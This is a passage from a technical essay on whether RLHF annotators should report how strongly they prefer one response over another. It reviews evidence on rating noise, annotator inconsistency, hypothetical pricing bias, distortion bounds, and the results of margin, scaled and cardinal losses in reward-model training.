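For comparisons it is some multiple of d × σo² / n, and the bounds on that multiple depend only on how widely the qualities vary relative to σo. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a longer analysis, also concludes that the better format depends on the two noise levels and the range of qualities. Collecting more judgements or adding more items does not change which format is better.

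The theorem rarely shows which format is better, though. If qualities lie within one σo of zero, the proven bounds put the multiple between 0.00002 and 10,000.

Suppose someone has a noisy impression of how much better one answer is than another, and can report either a number for the difference or only a choice of the better answer. If the two answers are equal in quality, a choice contains 64% as much statistical information about the difference as a number does, so 100 choices are as useful as 64 numbers. If the true difference is twice the standard deviation of the noise, a choice contains only 13% as much, and at three times it contains 1.5%. For closely matched answers, choosing is therefore better if it reduces the standard deviation of the noise by more than about 20%. For large differences, it would have to reduce the noise far more.

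All of this assumes that everyone is estimating the same true difference. When people want different things, we may be unable to work out the average difference even from a perfect record of their choices. One example is the population in which 25% of people strongly prefer A and 75% slightly prefer B.

Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one. A developer can do this for the areas of circles, but not for how much Carla cares about her kidneys, because there is no known answer to check her rating against.

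### Early evidence from translations and chatbots

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared the formats on German-to-English machine translations. Sixteen people rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose between the same translations, arranged in 400 pairs. Both groups saw a quarter of the material twice. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

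| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after rescaling each person's ratings | 0.28 | not applicable |
| People's agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

People were more consistent with themselves when choosing than when rating, but with so few participants the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). They found choosing only slightly easier (5.7 on a ten-point scale of ease, compared with 4.8 for rating). Raters struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other, and choosers had trouble when both options were similarly bad.

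Rescaling, which subtracts each person's average rating and divides by their standard deviation, improved agreement because some people habitually used one part of the scale. No similar correction exists for choices. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the most self-consistent people, agreement rose to 0.51 among the eight who gave ratings but only to 0.39 among the five who made choices. A reward model trained on the rescaled ratings also predicted translation quality better than one trained on choices, with a rank correlation of 0.22 compared with 0.13.

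The raters were careful volunteers with good German and English. In an earlier project on translated product titles, training on 148,000 star ratings from a shopping site's users had failed, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that ratings and choices can conflict. Their annotators rated single answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model, from 1 to 7. Annotators also judged the same answers in pairs, with the option of calling them equal. For 500 pairs, the results were:

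| | Chose "equal" | Chose the first answer | Chose the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats matched for only 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance given the same totals.

Ratings and choices disagreed mostly over ties, which makes the disagreement less damaging to ratings than it sounds. In 45% of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other did not. This is unsurprising, since annotators rated about 80% of answers above 4 and gave many a perfect 7. The two formats gave opposite winners in 14% of all pairs, and they agreed in 66% of the pairs where both gave a winner. Some of the conflict may also be ordinary disagreement between people, since different annotators seem to have provided the ratings and the choices.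 On choices alone, a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 63% of the time, with a tie on just one side counted as half a match.

But some conflicts seem to come from the question people are asked. In one case, choosers preferred an answer because it was dense and found the other dull, while raters marked the dense answer down for being dense and for not following the instructions. People may check a single answer against the request, but look for differences when they see two.

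### Asking the same person again

When a person answers the same question twice, disagreement between people can't explain any difference between their two answers. Recent studies have repeated questions in this way using responses from current models, with mixed results.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one of which used stored memories about them. They could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two about the same. Ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first said "much better" and 59% when they had first said "slightly better".

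If people pick each answer with a fixed probability, these rates imply that they pick their preferred answer 85% of the time when they call it much better and 71% of the time when they call it slightly better. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the answers is about 1.9 times as large in the first case as in the second. The strength labels therefore seem to contain some information, but the sample is small and the difference could be due to chance. A change from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as an inconsistency, although it may reflect little change of opinion. The researchers considered the "slightly better" labels too unreliable to use, so they tested their models only on the others.

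*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found much greater consistency on a different task. Annotators rated how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the order of the responses reversed. No rating changed by more than one point. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, with an alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. So people can apply a scale consistently and still apply it differently from each other. (Judging similarity may also be easier than judging how much an answer is worth.)

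*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in two existing datasets where the same person rated the same or similar content more than once. In PRISM, a person's scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 17% of the ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

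They then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had scored the same exchange twice, at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. One annotator gave the same routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, so the score may have depended on which considerations came to mind. One person gave a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases do not show how common the problem is.

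Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random changes of this kind do not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern could be a ceiling effect, though, because someone who scores almost everything above 85 cannot give two scores more than 15 points apart. The researchers also note that nobody yet knows whether removing these annotators improves reward models.

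Comparisons can be unreliable too. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses, and in 200 trials the experimenters swapped the responses so that the one a person had rejected appeared as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, their explanations of the choice they hadn't made were as long as those of their real choices and took as long to write. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had already found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

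A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence of a firm preference, and the same may be true of an intensity rating given confidently. The original choices weren't necessarily random, though, because some people who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted the response they had actually chosen.

### Different people, different scales

Even when each annotator rates consistently, adding their ratings together can mislead a developer, because annotators may interpret the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical.

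Rescaling corrects the simplest differences between raters, such as one person using only the top of the scale. Whitfill and Slocum similarly divide each of their five annotators' prices by that annotator's standard deviation. This suits their purpose because they want to learn one developer's preferences and treat the annotators as instruments for measuring those preferences.

Rescaling is much riskier when the aim is to add up different people's welfare because, like normalising utilities, it can hide real differences in intensity. If the 25% who prefer A by 1 have stronger preferences than the other 75% by the same ratio on every question, rescaling removes that difference and B wins by three to one.

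A developer could instead ask everyone to rate a few shared reference items, such as correcting a spelling mistake, and use those ratings to align the scales. But this works only if everyone cares equally about spelling, which is another assumption about how one person's utility compares with another's.

### Prices that nobody has to pay

Money has the same units for everyone, and economists have studied for decades how accurately people state what they would pay. The usual test compares these stated amounts with what people pay in real purchases, and the difference is called hypothetical bias.

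Estimates of its size vary widely:

- Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that stated prices were 21% too high on average.
- Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, examined 83 results from 28 studies, which included public goods. The median ratio of stated to actual values was 1.35, but the mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were very large, the highest being 25.
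- *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons in 50 papers, found that stated values were 3.2 times too high on average.

If everyone overstated every price by the same factor, the order of the prices and the ratios between them wouldn't change, so the bias would do no harm. But the bias seems to grow with the price. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger bias for expensive products, perhaps because people forget their budgets when they don't have to pay. Murphy and colleagues' model predicts almost no bias when people say $10, but overstatement by a factor of 1.5 when they say $21.50 and 2 when they say $32.50.

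Suppose a developer can train a model either to make one improvement that people price at $32.50 or to make three improvements that they price at $10 each. The stated prices favour the single improvement, by $32.50 to $30. After correcting for the predicted bias, it is worth only about $16, and the three smaller improvements are worth almost twice as much. (This is only an illustration, since the model describes average prices across studies of other goods, and nobody has measured the bias for chatbot answers.)

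Asking people to choose may also reduce bias here, but the two reviews disagree. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose among options with prices attached. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which mostly infer prices from such choices, produced about 10 percentage points more bias than asking for a price directly, as Whitfill and Slocum do.

### How much error the guarantees survive

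Amanatidis and colleagues point out that all of their upper bounds on distortion still hold, with larger constants, if every answer is within a constant factor of the true value.

To see why, suppose that people value every option and that each reported value is between 1/c and c times the true one. Let x be the best option and y the option with the highest reported total. Then

W(y) ≥ (reported total of y) / c ≥ (reported total of x) / c ≥ W(x) / c²

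The first and last steps each lose a factor of at most c, and the middle step holds because the rule picked y. Errors of up to a factor of c therefore raise the distortion from 1 to at most c², however many people and options there are. The same steps work for the top-λ rule, which asks people to value their λ favourite options. Its guarantee becomes

c² × (1 + (m − 1) / λ)

The constant can still matter a lot for short lists. With four answers and two questions per person, the rule guarantees a distortion of 2.5 if the numbers are exact. If they can be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the guarantee weakens to 10. The best known scoring rule for picking a single winner does better, achieving 8.33 from rankings alone, although it also needs unit-sum utilities.

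The maximum loss depends only on the ratio between the largest and smallest errors. If every report is between 2 and 3 times the true utility, the loss is at most a factor of 1.5. In the 25/75 population, A is worth 2.4 times as much as B. B could therefore win if its supporters overstated their utilities by a factor of 1.56 and A's supporters understated theirs by the same factor, since 1.56 × 1.56 is about 2.4.

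Personal scales can break the guarantee because nothing limits how much they differ. If Ana's numbers are ten times too large and Carla's are accurate, the bound becomes ten times worse, and at a factor of 1,000 it is too loose to be useful. Differing units cause this problem even if Ana and Carla are each perfectly consistent.

A shifted zero point can do even more damage. In the earlier example with 90 voters, suppose that each voter values their favourite option at 1 and every other option at 0, including b, everyone's second choice. We ask each voter to rate their top two options, but people don't like to call anything worthless, so they all give b a 0.2. Then b has a total of 18 and each of the nine favourites has 10, so the rule picks b and the distortion is infinite. This error is not within any constant factor, because 0.2 is not a multiple of zero. If everyone had rated all ten options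 and added 0.2 to each, the shift would have cancelled out. It does harm here because the rule counts an option as zero for every voter who was not asked about it.

Bounding the absolute error avoids this problem. If no report is wrong by more than δ, each option's average is wrong by at most δ, so the chosen option's average utility is at most 2δ below the best. On a scale from 0 to 1, errors of up to 0.07 could not make B win in the 25/75 population. Filos-Ratsikas and Kalantzis use the same idea to find nearly optimal stable matchings. They space their cut-offs evenly instead of at equal ratios, since extra precision about small values hardly affects total welfare. The number of questions their best method needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the welfare loss they allow, while with ratio cut-offs it grows with the inverse square of that loss. For annotation, this suggests that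 accuracy matters most for strong preferences.

### Using numbers that may be wrong

*Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) studies what a rule can guarantee when it is given everyone's ranking and numerical utilities of unknown accuracy. The paper treats these utilities as predictions and evaluates a rule by its consistency, which is its distortion when the predictions are correct, and its robustness, which is its distortion when they may be completely wrong. It assumes that each person's true utilities sum to one.

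Their first results are discouraging for rules that pick a single winner. Suppose the 90 voters report that they split their utility equally between their favourite and b. If the reports are right, b has a total utility of 45 and each favourite has 5. But the reports may be wrong and b may have no utility, so a rule that picks b has no finite robustness. A rule must therefore pick one of the favourites to have any protection against wrong reports, even though b has 9 times as much utility if the reports are right. With m options, this factor is m − 1.

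Knowing only which option is supposedly best helps even less. The rule still cannot safely pick b, and without the numbers it might pick the favourite that loses a factor of 41. With m options, its consistency is then of order m², no better than from rankings alone. (When preferences behave like distances, by contrast, Berger and co-authors showed that this one piece of information is enough for the best possible trade-off.)

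Between these extremes, the designer can choose how far to trust the numbers by setting a parameter λ between 1 and m. The best possible consistency is then of order λm, with robustness of order m³/λ. With λ = m, both are of order m², the same as ignoring the numbers. With λ = 1, correct numbers reduce the distortion to order m, but wrong ones raise it to order m³, which is worse than ignoring them. The rule that achieves this trade-off needs only each person's value for their favourite option, and no rule does better even with a number for every option.

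A lottery is much safer. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues suggest tossing a coin to choose between the option with the highest reported welfare and the one picked by the best ranking-based method. On average, this achieves at least half the welfare of the better of the two.

For the 90 voters, the earlier lottery based on rankings, which gives b half of the probability, has a distortion of about 2.2. If a coin toss decides whether to use this lottery or follow the numbers, the distortion is at most 1.4 when the numbers are right, because even the lottery provides at least 45% of the best possible welfare. When the numbers are wrong, it is at most 4.4. Following the numbers only a tenth of the time would change these limits to 2.0 when they are right and 2.4 when they are wrong.

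Since ordinary reward-model training rarely produces a lottery, a developer who wants this protection would have to train towards a mixture of two policies.

### Noise averages out, but bias does not

The 25/75 population illustrates the practical effects of different errors. A quarter of people prefer A by 1 and the rest prefer B by 0.137, so A is better by 0.147 on average.

Suppose that a developer asks each person how much better A is than B. Everyone's answer contains a random error that averages to zero. The number of people the developer needs depends on the standard deviation s of the error:

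n = 1.96² × (0.242 + s²) / 0.147²

The 0.242 is the variance of people's true preferences, and 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. With this many people, the developer has about a 50% chance of detecting A's advantage.

| Standard deviation of the error | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 87 |
| 1 | 220 |
| 2 | 750 |

An error of 1 is as large as the strongest preference in the population, so a single report is very weak evidence of that person's preference. But about 220 reports are enough, or about 450 for an 80% chance of detection. So if the errors are random and the developer wants only an average, poor agreement in a small study is not a good reason to reject intensity questions.

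Now suppose that people with strong preferences understate them, and that everyone else reports accurately:

| A preference of 1 becomes a report of | A's average reported advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.147 |
| 0.6 | 0.047 |
| 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.028 |

At 0.3, the average favours B however many people the developer asks. More data makes this worse because, if random errors have a standard deviation of 1, about 5,200 reports would be enough to make the wrong answer statistically significant.

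Ordinary rating scales could easily cause a bias of this size. Suppose the 25% say that A is "much better" and the 75% say that B is "slightly better". If the developer counts these as 2 points and 1 point, B wins by 0.25 points on average. A wins only if "much better" counts for more than three times as much as "slightly better". The true ratio is 7.3, but the developer can't learn that from the labels.

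Exaggerating weak preferences has the same effect. If the smallest difference people can report is 0.35, and the form doesn't let them call the answers equal, the majority's 0.137 becomes 0.35 and B wins again. This may happen often if, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, people tend to give an opinion when asked, even if they don't have one.

Random errors can also cause bias at the ends of a scale. Suppose the form accepts only numbers between −1 and 1, and people whose impression falls outside that range give the nearest allowed number. Someone who prefers A by 1 can then err only downward. With errors of standard deviation 1, their average report falls from 1 to 0.61, while the majority's average report for B falls from 0.137 to 0.093. A's lead shrinks from 0.15 to 0.08.

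Asking the same people again would not reveal these biases, because someone who compresses the scale will probably compress it the same way next time. Economists discovered hypothetical bias by making people pay for things they had priced. Whitfill and Slocum say collecting real payments for chatbot answers would also be ideal, but they used stated prices, as an annotation project normally would.

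## What happens when reward models are trained on intensity

Biased intensity ratings can still improve a model if they contain enough information, which developers can test by training on them. Chatbot developers have collected judgements of strength since at least 2023, and they can use them for three purposes. They can weight prompts, so that correcting dangerous medical advice counts for more in training than polishing a birthday poem. They can weight people, so that Carla's strong preference can outweigh Ana's and Ben's mild ones. They can also reduce label noise, because if annotators often get "slightly better" wrong, a reward model may learn more by relying on their other labels.

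Distortion theory is mainly about weighting people, so evidence that intensity helps with one of the other two purposes doesn't show that it helps with weighting.

### Llama 2 and the margin

For Llama 2, its 2023 family of chat models, Meta had annotators write a prompt, choose the better of two responses and label it significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. (The last label also covered "unsure".) Over 14 weekly batches they made about 1.4 million comparisons. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, Meta used the strength labels by subtracting a margin m from the score gap in the usual loss:

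loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Stronger labels get larger margins. With m = 3, an answer that scores 3 higher than its rival has a loss of 0.69, the same as a tie would have without a margin, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta tried two sets of margins and measured how often the reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on held-out comparisons:

| Margins, from strongest label to weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
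|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on average, and by 1.6 points on the pairs with the strongest labels, which Meta considered the most important for improving the chatbot. But the margins also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to shifts like this.

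The test measures only order. A reward model could be wrong about the size of every difference and still score 100%.

Meta dropped the margin a year later. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the margin helped less as the dataset grew. A plausible reason is that a larger dataset contains more comparisons of similar pairs, so choice frequencies supply some of the information the margin had added. Strong labels had also become rarer during Llama 2's development, because better models produced more pairs that annotators could hardly tell apart. Lambert reports that most developers who collect strength labels still reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

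### Why a margin cannot rescue a small minority

The Llama results say little about weighting people, because the margin loss is badly suited to it. Suppose Ana and Ben label answer A "slightly better" (1 point) and Carla labels answer B "significantly better" (3 points). Four ways of training on their feedback give different results:

| Loss | How it uses strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | Not at all | A scores 0.69 higher |
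| Margin | Subtracts the points from the score gap | A scores 1.03 higher |
| Scaled | Multiplies each person's loss by their points | B scores 0.41 higher |
| Squared error | Predicts exact utility differences | B scores 0.20 higher |

The margin makes Carla's position worse. When the two scores are equal, each person's comparison pulls on the gap with force σ(m), which is 0.5 without a margin, 0.73 with a margin of 1 and 0.95 with a margin of 3. Carla's 0.95 is much less than Ana's and Ben's combined 1.46. However large her margin, her pull cannot exceed 1, which Ana and Ben together reach without any margin. Under this loss, a minority of a third or less can never win, however strongly its members feel.

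The scaled loss comes from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*:

loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With two answers, training on intensity ratings is a weighted vote in which the answer with more points gets the higher score. If the points were exact utility differences, that answer would also have the higher utilitarian welfare.

The result then depends on how many points each label is worth, which is a matter of convention. In the earlier 25/75 population, if labels are worth 3 and 1 points, the strong minority falls just short of winning. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes another scale, from a reward model called INF-ORM, in which GPT-4o assigns each pair one of three grades, worth 1, 3 and 10 points. With those weights, the minority would win easily.

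### The same answers under four losses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, also ran the most direct comparison of these methods on human labels. Their annotators rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model on 6,766 of these pairs and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 choices between a better and a worse answer.

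| Training method | From scratch | Starting from the model trained on helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | not applicable |

When models were trained from scratch, adding the margin didn't improve the score, while scaling the loss raised it by 1.2 points. Most of that gain came from difficult chat questions and safety, and accuracy on maths and coding fell from 97.9 to 96.0. Models trained on ratings of single answers did about as well as those trained on graded comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the feedback matters little as long as the loss makes full use of it. They also found that the two formats complement each other, since a model trained on ratings and then on scaled comparisons did better than models trained on only one of them.

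These differences are small enough to treat with caution. The test has about 3,000 questions, so each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point. The researchers also chose a separate learning rate for each method.

The gains almost disappeared when chatbots were trained directly on the same pairs with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm while keeping the same reward model had a much larger effect, raising the score from 58.6 to 85.0.

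### What happens to disagreement before training

Three to five people judged most pairs in HelpSteer2, so the dataset could in principle show whether a strong minority should outweigh a weak majority. But the researchers removed most pairs with that kind of disagreement before training. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair, discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and averaged the rest. They also discarded pairs whose average rounded to zero. These steps raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

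This filter would have dropped the pair that Ana, Ben and Carla judged. Ana and Ben each favoured A by one point and Carla favoured B by three, so their labels are four points apart. If five people had judged the pair, with three slightly preferring A and two strongly preferring B, the filter would have kept only the three labels that agreed. The pair would then have entered training as "A is slightly better", with no record of the two strong preferences for B.

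Such conflicts are not rare. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 15% of the examples in HelpSteer2 and 11% of those in MultiPref, another preference dataset. It also tested reward models trained on each annotator's label instead of the majority's choice. This preserves the disagreement, but with a plain loss, Carla's label still counts as only one vote in three.

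Filtering out disagreements makes sense if they mean somebody made a mistake. It then reduces noise, and the remaining strength labels determine how much each pair counts. But a model trained on the filtered data can't show whether weighting people by intensity would help, because the filter has removed the disagreements, where the weighting would matter.

NVIDIA used the same procedure for a larger dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions labelled its 40,476 pairs, which cover general questions, science, coding and 13 languages besides English. Reward models trained on this dataset with the scaled loss beat the best published results by about 10 points on two benchmarks. But the prompts, answers, annotators and underlying model had also changed, so the improvement isn't evidence that the strength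 labels helped.

Annotators hired through Scale AI most often called one response "better", while labels from those hired through another company, Translated, usually averaged out near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgements. The multilingual prompts that Translated handled may also have been easier, which would make the responses more alike. Under the scaled loss, a pair labelled "better" counts twice as much as one labelled "slightly better". How a company trains its annotators could therefore change which prompts most influence a reward model.

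### Newer tests of strength labels

In September 2026, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser tested margins on HelpSteer3's labels again in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two sizes of Llama with plain DPO and with a version that subtracts a margin of 1, 2 or 3 units according to the label. They used a separate reward model to judge which method produced better responses.

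| Model | Wins for the margin version, 400 prompts | Wins for the margin version, 800 other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 50.5% | 50.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 58.1% | 54.8% |

The smaller model showed no measurable gain, and the larger one gained a little, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 58% on the 800 prompts. That interval does not account for variation between training runs, and each method had only one run.

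Khorasani and colleagues improved their results with two changes. They divided each response's score by the response's length and learned a scale for each prompt that reduces the weight of prompts where the labels seem less certain. The full method won 65.3% of the 800 comparisons with plain DPO. Without the learned scale, it won 56.6%. SimPO, an existing method that also adjusts for length but uses no strength labels, won 58.9%. So most of the improvement seems to come from something other than asking people how much better an answer is.

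They also tested whether strength labels predict agreement. They set aside one annotator's label at a time and looked at cases where the others all preferred the same response. The remaining annotator agreed 96.4% of the time when the others' labels were weak and 100% of the time when they were stronger. But HelpSteer3's filter could produce this pattern by itself, because it excludes items whose labels differ by three points or more. If two annotators both say "better", which is 2 points, anyone who prefers the other response is at least three points away from them, so no such disagreement can appear in the data.

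In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) show annotators two comparisons and ask which preference is stronger, instead of asking for a strength label on each. The comparisons can come from different prompts, so an annotator could say that choosing the better medical answer matters more than choosing the better poem, without giving either a number. In training, the model's current score gap on the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one.

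They simulated this on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama six times with each method:

| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Wins against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | not applicable |
| The same margin for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Score difference as a margin | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Score difference as a weight | 72.1% | 53.7% |
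| Which difference is larger, random pairs of comparisons | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Which difference is larger, every comparison equally represented | 80.0% | 57.8% |

A constant margin contains no information about intensity, yet it won 54.9% of the time, so part of the benefit of margins does not come from intensity. The margin also did better than the weight here, whereas the weight did better for HelpSteer2's reward models. The method that predicted preferences best did not produce the best responses, which is a reason to be cautious about accuracy figures like Meta's.

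Asking which of two differences is larger worked at least as well as giving the model the exact score differences. But the labels came from language models' scores, or in a smaller experiment from GPT-4.1-mini, not from people, and the reward model used to evaluate the results was trained on the same dataset. People might find it hard to compare an improvement in a medical answer with one in a poem, and they would have to read four responses for each comparison.

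Estimates of preference strength can also help with noisy labels when annotators weren't asked about intensity. According to Chittepu and colleagues, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimates strength from the average score gap across several reward models. On the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss fell quickly while the loss on new data rose, a sign of overfitting. Combining a margin with softer labels, which treat the recorded choice as less than certain, worked particularly well on these pairs. Because the reward models were trained on ordinary choices, this method doesn't require asking annotators any extra questions.

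### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum had annotators label more than 25,000 pairs of responses with the most they would be happy to pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena and an older Anthropic dataset. Annotators gave one of the highest amounts for an answer about data structures when the other response was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and one of the lowest for a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family".

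Their training method makes the score gap match the price w:

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

They also give a version, cardinal DPO (CDPO), that trains the language model directly, as DPO does. It replaces each response's score with λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference policy.

With this loss, how much a comparison changes the two scores depends on how far the gap between them is from the price. If the scores start out equal, an improvement priced at $10 changes them ten times as much as one priced at $1. A few important prompts can therefore outweigh many trivial ones. But errors in high prices also do the most damage, and research on hypothetical payments suggests that people exaggerate high prices more than low ones.

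Only five people, undergraduates and freelancers paid about $15 an hour, supplied the labels. Each pair had one annotator. On a small separate set that several annotators judged, they agreed about 67% of the time, and they received bonuses for agreement. Those bonuses suit a developer who wants everyone to apply the same standard, but they would discourage someone like Carla from reporting an unusual need. The final dataset also mixes two units, because annotators valued improvements in money in some sessions and relative to a reference improvement in others.

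Whitfill and Slocum offer two pieces of evidence that the prices contain information that choices lack. First, the prices cluster more tightly around their centre than they would under a logistic curve. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, but it is weak evidence because the model only makes an assumption about the noise in each choice, not about how the true differences vary from pair to pair. Second, CDPO predicted the prices of new pairs with 56% less squared error than DPO. CDPO should have an advantage here because it trained on prices and DPO did not, but the result does show that the prices were not pure noise.

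### Three experiments with prices

The first experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators chose the better response to each prompt, stated a price for the improvement and then said which model they preferred overall. With so few prompts, DPO in effect takes a majority vote and favours the model that wins at least two of the three, while CDPO favours the model with the higher total price.

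CDPO picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. They disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16. Both methods counted as right when an annotator liked the two models equally, which must have happened 12 times, since 44 and 16 add up to 60. In the other 36 cases, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO four times.

This is the best evidence that people's prices reflect how they trade one prompt off against another, but it has weaknesses. The same person gave the prices and the final verdict, and may have reached the verdict by roughly adding up the prices. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one because its early results were promising, so the true advantage may be smaller. Counting the prompts each model won matched the final verdict five times out of six, which suggests that most of these trade-offs were easy.

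In the second experiment, the researchers replaced people with a reward model, fine-tuned on their price data, that scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. CDPO received the exact difference between the scores and DPO only its sign. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method, and CDPO raised the average score about 50% more than DPO did. CDPO's score after 2,000 training steps was already higher than DPO's after 14,000. They conclude that price labels would be a better choice than rankings even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many.

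That conclusion depends on noise-free intensity labels. In the simulation, the same reward model produced the labels and scored the results, so CDPO trained on exact values of the quantity being measured. The choices were also noise-free, which is the worst case for DPO. The experiment therefore gives an upper limit on what intensity labels might achieve, but it can't show how much of the advantage would remain with human annotators.

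The third experiment used the annotators' real prices and the same training procedure. The table shows how often each model favoured the response that the annotator had preferred:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
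| Pairs that differ in substance, according to Claude | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style, according to Claude | 66.7% | 55.6% |

CDPO would produce this pattern if it shifted effort from trivial improvements to important ones. It gets about as many pairs right as DPO, but the pairs it gets right matter more. Claude's ratings are useful here because they don't depend on the annotators' prices, although a language model may rate importance differently than a user would.

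However, both models' accuracy is close to 50%, which is what guessing would achieve, and on important or substantive pairs both do worse than guessing. The style figures are six ninths and five ninths, which would be consistent with a very small number of style pairs. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4 and DPO won 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as almost 55% more wins, but with 500 prompts that is about 30 wins against 19, a gap that could be due to chance.

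The results also depend heavily on λ, the weight on staying close to the reference policy. The figures above are for λ = 0.1. At 0.01, CDPO's accuracy rises to 65.0% and DPO's is 50.0%. At 0.25, both fall to 34.0%, far below what guessing would achieve. CDPO does at least as well as DPO at every setting, but its reported advantage at λ = 0.1 is half a point, while the choice of λ changes its accuracy by 31 points. The two methods score nearly the same on tests of factual knowledge.

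### Which use of intensity each study tests

| Study | Where the strength comes from | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | One annotator's label | Weighting prompts and reducing noise, together |
| Wang and colleagues on HelpSteer2 | An average of similar labels | Weighting prompts and reducing noise, together |
| Khorasani and colleagues | An average of similar labels | Weighting prompts and reducing noise, together |
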